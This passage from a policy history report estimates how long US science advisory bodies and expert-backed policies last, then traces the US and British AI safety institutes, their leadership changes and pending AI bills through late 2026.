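Adding more cases is of limited help. If we include the Office of Science and Technology, which supported PSAC, and its replacement, OSTP, three of the four bodies have ended and only OSTP survives.

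Suppose every such body has the same chance, *p*, of having closed by 2026. A standard way to find the range of plausible values is to ask how low or high *p* could be before the actual result became very surprising:

- At the low end, three or more endings in four cases should happen only 2.5% of the time. The chance of three or more is 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴, which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.194.
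- At the high end, three or fewer endings should happen only 2.5% of the time. The chance of three or fewer is 1 − *p*⁴, which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.994.

Three endings in four cases therefore fit a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Closure could be fairly unusual or almost certain.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the four cases as independent. Nixon closed PSAC and its supporting office at the same time and partly for the same reasons. The choice of cases is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding PCAST, which still exists, and the committee that Carter abolished in 1977 would give four endings in six cases and a range of about 22% to 96%.

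### What happened to the policies

Policies have survived much better than the bodies behind them. The table covers 20 outcomes that people have credited to scientists in or advising government. Credit is "shown" if the evidence meets all three conditions. Party changes are changes in the party holding the White House between the policy's start and its end, or 2026 if it has not ended. For the British target, they are changes in the governing party.

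| Policy | Year made | Legal form | Credit to the experts | Party changes | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to deploy missile defences | About 1958 | Executive decision | Shown | 1 | Ended 1967 |
| NASA | 1958 | Statute | Shown | 10 | In force |
| Pentagon research chief | 1958 | Statute | Partly shown | 10 | In force, as an under secretary |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 1961 | Statute | Not shown | 4 | Abolished 1999 |
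| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Treaty | Partly shown | 9 | In force |
| Pesticide registration rules | 1964 | Statute | Shown | 9 | In force |
| Renunciation of biological weapons | 1969 | Executive decision, then treaty | Partly shown | 8 | In force |
| End of the supersonic airliner | 1971 | Vote on funding | Partly shown | 8 | Still cancelled |
| Ban on most uses of DDT | 1972 | Agency decision | Partly shown | 8 | In force |
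| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Treaty | Not shown | 4 | Ended 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1987 | Treaty | Shown | 6 | In force |
| Limits on employers' lie detector tests | 1988 | Statute | Shown | 6 | In force |
| Global Change Research Act | 1990 | Statute | Not shown | 6 | In force, but work on the next report has stopped |
| Endangerment finding | 2009 | Agency decision | Shown | 3 | Rescinded 2026, in court |
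| Scientific integrity policies | 2010 | Executive decision | Shown | 3 | Partly in force |
| Limits on power plants' carbon dioxide | 2015 | Agency rule | Not shown | 1 | Repealed 2019 |
| White House global health directorate | 2015 | Executive decision | Not shown | 1 | Dissolved 2018 |
| Membership of the Paris agreement | 2016 | Executive decision | Not shown | 3 | Left 2020, rejoined 2021, left again 2026 |
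| Hearing aids without a prescription | 2017 | Statute | Partly shown | 2 | In force |
| Britain's 2050 net zero target | 2019 | Statute | Shown | 1 | In force |

PSAC deserves only part of the credit for Nixon's decision on biological weapons. Kissinger asked for a PSAC panel on chemical and biological warfare, and its report went to him and Nixon. Nixon then gave up all offensive research on biological weapons, which surprised the panel. When the panel asked how he meant to treat toxins, the poisons that living things produce, he gave those up too. A treaty banning biological and toxin weapons followed in 1972. Garwin, who was on the panel, says its technical work was only a small part of the government's activity on the subject at the time.

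Of the 20 policies, 12 are fully in force, one is partly in force and seven have ended. Among the 14 for which the experts deserve at least some credit, 11 are fully in force and two have ended. Hindsight may explain part of this encouraging result. People have more reason to argue over who deserves credit for a successful policy, and historians have had decades to find the evidence for the older policies.

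Policies seem much more likely to last when they rest on a statute or treaty. Ten of the 12 statutes and treaties are still in force, and the other two, the arms control agency and the missile treaty, lasted 38 and 30 years. Of the seven policies that rested on an executive or agency decision alone, only the DDT ban is still in force. The airliner fits neither group.

Some of this difference is probably due to the subjects. Five of the seven executive policies date from 2009 or later, and three of those five concern climate change, which divides the parties much more than pesticide labels do. The endings are also not independent, since Trump's two administrations account for four of the seven. Survival is weak evidence that a policy is durable if opponents have barely tried to reverse it. Pesticide registration numbers have survived nine changes of party probably because few people have had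 any reason to remove them.

### Larger studies of agencies and programmes

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used a much larger sample of 426 administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997, which he drew from the government's official manual. He found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work.

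The agencies in the sample existed for a combined 6,550 years, so they ended at a rate of about 3.8% a year. The rate for PSAC and OTA was not much higher, at about 5%. On this evidence, the two advisory bodies were not unusually likely to end.

Lewis then estimated how an agency's circumstances changed its hazard rate, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. He found that:

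- an agency was at about 67% more risk under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created
- risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency
- a complete swing, from one party controlling everything to the other doing so, raised the risk by 236%
- agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action

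He found no clear effect from an agency having its own budget line, which he used as a sign of size. This counts slightly against the view that OTA was an easy target because it was small, though a budget line is a crude measure of how many supporters an agency has.

PSAC and OTA don't fit these averages well. Nixon belonged to the same party as Eisenhower, PSAC's founder, so in Lewis's terms PSAC ended under a friendly president. OTA closed when Republicans held Congress and a Democrat was president, although divided government usually lowers the risk of closure. The averages could still be right, since they describe hundreds of agencies and don't have to match every case. But anyone using party control to predict when either body would end would probably have picked the wrong year.

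The study provides limited evidence about advisers. It excludes purely advisory bodies, so its sample includes OTA but not PSAC. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. The rate at which the government stopped doing the work would therefore be lower than his 59% rate for organisations.

His result also depended on including short-lived agencies. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman, which Lewis criticises, compared the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 (about 6%) had ended. Kaufman's method missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. The old belief that government agencies are permanent seems to have come largely from samples like this.

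In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell reached a conclusion about programmes similar to Lewis's. They followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and found that the government regularly restructured, resized and ended them. A programme's survival depended partly on how much the parties' strength in Congress had changed since its creation. Programmes are closer to policies than to advisory bodies, so these findings are a reason not to read too much into the 12 survivors out of 20.

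### Three orders to cut advisory committees

The roughly one thousand federal advisory committees are a closer match for PSAC. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* calculated from government data that an average of 39 had closed and 47 had opened each year since 1997. About 4% therefore closed in an average year, very close to the rate for Lewis's agencies.

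Presidents have tried three times to cut the number of federal advisory committees sharply. Clinton's 1993 order reduced the total by about a third in four years. But it called for cuts only among committees not required by statute, and the number of statutory committees fell only from 444 to 422, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order to Reduce the Number of Federal Advisory Committees*.

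Trump's order of June 2019 also exempted committees required by statute, which made up 542 of the 1,019 active in 2017. The Congressional Research Service estimated that agencies would have to close at least 144 of the rest. Eos reported that EPA soon lost two panels, one on environmental laboratories and one on environmental policy and technology. But Biden revoked the order in 2021, and by 2023 the total was back up to 1,021, two more than in 2017, though many of the individual committees may have been different.

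The cuts of 2025 went much further. The federal government closed about 160 advisory committees in the fiscal year to September, or 15% of the total, and created only six. Biden's administration closed six of the 160 before it left office. Almost a third of the closures went against the recommendation of the agency concerned.

Science panels seem to have been cut more than others. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 27% of active science committees as ended or disbanded in Trump's first six months. A *Nature* analysis, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, found that NASA had closed 6 of its 11 committees and the National Science Foundation 14 of 52. The health department closed 77, up from two the year before.

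Some of the work continued in another form. The National Institutes of Health dissolved more than two dozen boards that reviewed grant applications and gave much of their work to temporary panels. The Energy Department replaced six specialist committees with one general one. One former member doubted whether one committee could know enough about every field, so the quality of the advice may still have fallen.

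The count omits other losses. Homeland Security kept about a dozen panels but left them without members. The National Institutes of Health did not convene a management review board that Congress requires. Scientific American also reports that the health department's committees held 91 open meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

### Less famous bodies

People remember PSAC and OTA partly because they closed amid public disputes. Bodies that carried on get less attention, so relying on famous cases probably overstates the risk of closure. Four other bodies provide a useful check on this.

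The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which is required by statute, has reviewed the safety of American nuclear reactors since the 1950s. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and limit its reviews to "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. The committee still exists, and Nuclear News' *ACRS seeking new committee member* (2026) reported in July that it was recruiting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), a draft bill from the same month, would keep the committee but rewrite its membership rules.

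On January 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Science Board, which had advised the Pentagon since 1956, to merge with the newer Defense Innovation Board as the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, said the aim was to end overlapping groups that delayed decisions. The combined board had 33 appointments after the second round. So the advisory function has survived, but it is too early to say whether the new board will be as willing as the old one to criticise weapons programmes.

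JASON, a group of academic scientists that works under contract, nearly ended in 2019, when the Pentagon decided not to keep its contract. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reported that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency gave the group a contract until January 2020. Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using the group. The Pentagon requested no money for this, so the House added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. JASON now has about 70 members. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists an order worth up to $7 million to support its work through February 2027.

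JASON probably survived largely because it had more than one customer, whereas PSAC served only the president and OTA served only Congress. When the Pentagon withdrew, another agency was already interested in JASON's work and could pay for it.

The fourth body was the State Department's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board, which Garwin chaired. The George W. Bush administration dismissed the whole board in 2001. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001), the department rebuilt it in 2005 with new members under Fred Thompson, a former Republican senator, and soon renamed it the International Security Advisory Board. It had 23 members in 2012, and ExecutiveGov (2022) listed new appointments ten years later. Its status in 2026 is unclear.

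None of the four bodies simply disappeared, which supports the suspicion that the famous cases make closure look more common than it is. But all four lost members, work, money or their separate existence at some point. The reactor committee and the Defense Science Board went through nine changes of the president's party without a comparable cut, then each suffered one within 13 months of the tenth. A body's long survival may not be good evidence that it is safe if presidents have become more willing to close such bodies or remove their members.

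The reactor committee, the Defense Science Board and JASON each faced ten changes of party in the White House. If the merger counts as an ending, they survived in 29 of these 30 cases. Adding them to the earlier count for PSAC and OTA raises the survival rate from four out of five (80%) to 33 out of 35 (94%).

This new figure overstates survival, because a body that has lasted since the 1950s adds ten changes of power to the count, while one that closed early adds only a few. Obscure closures are also easy to miss. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that the Navy had ended its long-standing research advisory committee shortly before the Pentagon dropped JASON, and neither total includes that committee. The yearly closure rates of about 4% for agencies and for advisory committees are better guides for ordinary times, since they come from official lists that include little-known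 bodies. That rate would have been far too low for the health department's committees in 2025.

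## AI risk researchers in government since 2023, compared with the earlier cases

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each set up an institute to test advanced AI models, and both institutes hired researchers who thought such models could become extremely dangerous. Both institutes still exist in December 2026. The American institute's directors have left quickly and it has stopped publishing its results, while the British institute has had more money and steadier leadership.

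### The American institute under two presidents

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within days. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and no law required it to exist.

In April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, then founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at perhaps 10 to 20%. A month before his appointment was announced, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if he got the job. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called the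 institute's new leaders "the best in their fields" in a Commerce Department statement. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. A second order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks, and Fortune (2025) reported fears of severe staff cuts. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees and had left its staff out of an AI summit in Paris. The institute was about fifteen months old, so many of its staff had probably not served long enough to gain the right to appeal. How long Christiano stayed is less clear.

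The institute survived, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But Lutnick also said that CAISI would keep evaluating commercial AI systems. In September 2025 it published a study of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

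### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, where his research included how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. He lost the job within days, and there are two published accounts of why.

Mitchell reported on April 23 that the Commerce Department said it had selected someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post, as summarised by Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, instead reported that Burns already held the post and had to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* likewise reports that the administration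 pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Post's account seems more likely because, unlike the department's, it explains the sudden change. The Post's version also suggests that the White House and the Commerce Department were barely talking to each other, since Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer from December 2024.

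His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He was an experienced science administrator, not an AI risk researcher. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) reported on July 20 that he was leaving after about three months.

A Commerce official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced him as the centre's "next Director". Arvind Raman, an engineer who had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

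### Less publication and more White House control

The centre expanded its testing work during the same months, adding agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Trump's policies, and that both were still in effect.

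On June 2 Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

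Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the classified work but argued that the centre's public reports helped outside researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The centre had not resumed publishing by November.

The centre had meanwhile become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing an October report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months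 earlier, which would be around when Burns lost his job.

The arrangement was informal when the Associated Press described it on November 8 (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently begun reporting to a White House office at its request. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still worked there. Some critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others thought closeness to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money.

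### Clayton's task force and the PCAST report

On October 4 Trump gave the main coordinating job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was named to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", after Trump's preferred term for AI. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four leaders is an AI researcher, and no statute gives the group authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

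According to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It adopted its charter on October 15, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. In an interview the next day, Clayton said the first meeting had set up protocols, committees and a study of risk (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

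PCAST will write that study. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

In late September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. On December 3 the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, including the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). PCAST's members include the heads of Nvidia and Meta and a founder of Google, who all have a direct interest in what its report recommends about controlling models. Kratsios, who would manage the officials moved from the testing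 centre, also co-chairs PCAST.

### Britain's institute

Britain began slightly earlier. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build "God-like AI". That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the science and technology department. Like the American institute, it had no statute of its own.

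Labour kept the institute after winning the general election of July 2024. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, shortly after the American vice president, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The new name reflected a greater emphasis on crime and national security, but the institute continued to test models and do research. It remained in place after Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026.

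The British institute has had about eight times the funding of the American one, which gets $10 million a year. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the British government has also exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits so it can compete with AI companies for staff.

Jade Leung is probably the best example of a British AI risk expert who kept an official position. She worked on AI governance at OpenAI before joining the AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. She later also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on September 23, announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the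 government's AI taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Burnham's government had not yet named a new adviser.

### The four outcomes so far

| Outcome | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Kelly left soon after the change of president; Christiano's case is unclear | Leung stayed through both changes, then moved to smaller roles |
| Body | Survived, with two new names | Survived, with one new name |
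| Function | Testing expanded, but public reports stopped | Survived |
| Policy | Biden's order revoked; voluntary testing agreements renegotiated | No lasting policy shown |

The survival of the two bodies is weak evidence that they are safe from closure. Federal agencies and advisory committees have closed at a rate of about 4% a year, which would give a new body an 88% chance of lasting three years. PSAC also survived its first change of party, but closed twelve years later.

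Kelly's departure was fairly normal too, since new presidents have usually replaced the science adviser. The quick turnover of 2026 was much less normal. Burns and Fall both left in the middle of a president's term, and even the six science advisers between 1957 and 1973 averaged about two and a half years in the job.

Neither country yet has a policy that meets the test for lasting influence. The American testing agreements come closest, because the institute negotiated them under Biden and they continued under Trump. But they are voluntary, and there is no public evidence that Christiano's advice produced them. In Britain, Labour came to office promising binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In its farewell to Leung, the British government credits her with helping to shape its approach to AI, but does not identify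 a decision that followed her advice. Much of the relevant advice is still confidential, so Leung and others may have had more influence than public evidence shows.

### Do the earlier mechanisms apply?

PSAC was most influential when its chairman saw the president directly. The American AI institute never had such access. Its director answered to the head of NIST, who answered to the commerce secretary. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the officials Politico named as taking part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos included Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several White House aides. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon dealt with Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, when it raised safety concerns about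 Anthropic.

The American case fits the earlier pattern in that the centre had little access and no clear influence on major decisions. Whether more access would bring more influence has not yet been properly tested. Moving three officials to the White House would give them access, but as government employees reporting to political appointees, they would find it much harder to bring bad news than PSAC's members, who were outsiders with secure careers elsewhere. Leung had both a technical job and direct access to the prime minister, which is closer to Killian's position under Eisenhower, but there is still little evidence of what she achieved with it.

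There is no sign that Burns or Fall criticised the administration publicly, so public dissent, which helped to end PSAC, does not explain the AI cases. According to the Post, Burns lost his job because of where he had previously worked, and before he had time to say anything. The halt to public reports more closely resembles the earlier cases, since Nixon's White House also kept Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner secret. The fear of retaliation that the Associated Press found suggests that the centre's staff, like earlier advisers, must also choose between speaking out and keeping their access. Most have apparently kept quiet, so nobody knows how the administration would treat an open dissenter.

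Congress closed OTA by cutting off its funding, and nobody has done this to either AI institute. But the American centre would be easy to cut, because its budget is less than a quarter of OTA's last full budget after inflation. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and OTA had no commercial backers of that size. Such backing could protect the centre, though it is also awkward for an organisation that is supposed to judge its backers' products. On balance, the small budget explains the centre's limited capacity much better than it explains the loss of its directors or its public reports.

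Legal duty is the comparison that fits best. No law required the centre to publish its evaluations, so officials could stop them with an instruction. Environmental groups could sue over a late climate assessment, but Budd could only write a letter. The new classified testing has a written mandate, but only from an executive order, which the next president could revoke as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. A legal duty might not have saved the centre's directors, since the sixth National Climate Assessment was required by law and its authors still lost their roles.

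Rebuilding has been faster than after 1973, when it took three years in the White House, or after 1995, when it took seven in Congress. Trump's administration threatened the AI institute's staff in February 2025 but expanded the institute's testing in May 2026. Alarm about Mythos and similar models seems to have had an effect a little like Sputnik's. As in the 1970s, the rebuilt system is less independent. Intelligence and security agencies now control much of the testing, and the White House is supervising the centre more closely.

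Britain's institute has no more legal protection than the American one, so a statute cannot explain why it has done better. The more likely reasons are that both main parties wanted it and the government funded it properly. Both the support and the funding could end. Britain's Climate Change Committee also had support from both parties, until the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the law that established it.

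### Where the comparison is weak

A few companies have much of the best knowledge of AI. The government could find experts on missiles or the atmosphere at universities and its own laboratories, but it depends on AI companies for access to their newest models. The companies also have far more money to spend on persuasion. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer.

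This difference is real, but some earlier advisers also had ties to industry. Garwin worked for IBM, and OTA regularly put company officials on its panels alongside their critics. Britain has hired people away from AI companies by paying them enough. Even good experts need access to the models, however, and the American testing agreements are voluntary. A company could withdraw from them, an option that weapons contractors did not have with the Pentagon.

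An expert's former employer can also be a political liability. Burns seems to have lost his post over a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had nothing to do with his own work. In a partial precedent, the Environmental Protection Agency barred holders of its research grants from its committees in 2017. That rule excluded a large group of university scientists, but many others remained. A large share of leading AI safety researchers have worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a quarrel with one company could exclude a good part of the field. The historical closure rates do not account for this, so they probably make AI experts' jobs look safer than they are.

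AI researchers also disagree about the danger far more than climate scientists disagree about the causes of warming, so a government that dislikes one expert's view can easily find a respectable expert with a different one. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5%.

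But scientific agreement did not stop the administration from rescinding the endangerment finding, which it did on legal grounds even though the science had become stronger. PSAC and OTA are also better precedents for advice from divided experts than the climate cases. Physicists such as Edward Teller and Hans Bethe openly disagreed about missile defence, and OTA's method was to bring opponents together on one panel. The disagreement among AI researchers is a good reason to expect officials to pick advisers who suit them, but a weaker reason to think that expert advice on AI cannot work.

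AI also changes within months. A report that took 18 months, like a typical OTA assessment, would describe models that few people still used. A gap in leadership matters more too. By early November, the centre had been without a permanent director for almost four months, long enough for companies to release several new models.

PSAC shows that expert advice can be fast. Its subcommittee took only a few weeks to recommend a civilian space agency, and its missile panel updated its advice every year. Presidents still serve four-year terms and Congress still passes budgets one year at a time, so the old closure rates may remain a fair guide to how long advisory bodies last. They are probably too optimistic about how long policies that depend on technical details will last. Biden's order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that would have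 needed regular revision even if Trump had kept the order. The ozone treaty addressed a similar problem by requiring a review every four years, but AI rules would need review much more often.

The centre tests models as well as giving advice, so PSAC and OTA may be the wrong comparison. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Bodies that do practical work may last longer than those that only advise. The Congressional Budget Office survived in 1995 partly because Congress needed its estimates. Similarly, AI companies and security agencies now have uses for the centre's tests.

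The broader studies of government agencies weaken this objection, because they cover operating agencies and found a closure rate close to PSAC's and OTA's. Testing also creates opponents, since a bad result can hurt a company's sales. The halt to publication shows that a government can keep the tests it finds useful but stop making them public.

### Bills that would give evaluators a basis in law

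The centre manages the agreements with companies, evaluates foreign models and in theory coordinates other agencies' work on AI risk. None of these duties is written into law, and Transformer argues that more money alone might not give it enough authority to carry them out.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also supports reviving OTA, wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST by statute. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which sets out a framework for governing the most advanced models.

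Three stronger proposals were before Congress or in draft by early December, according to a later Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
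- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for evaluators' access, because companies could no longer end it by leaving a voluntary agreement. Schiff's MONITOR Act would do more to ensure that evaluators' findings were used, because an evaluation would feed into a decision that somebody had to make, much as a finding of danger under the Clean Air Act obliged the government to regulate. But because the regulator would have the power to approve products, the president could probably dismiss its head at will under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

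None of these proposals is law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again in the new Congress. Democrats will then be in charge, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but Trump could veto a bill and has so far preferred voluntary agreements with the companies.
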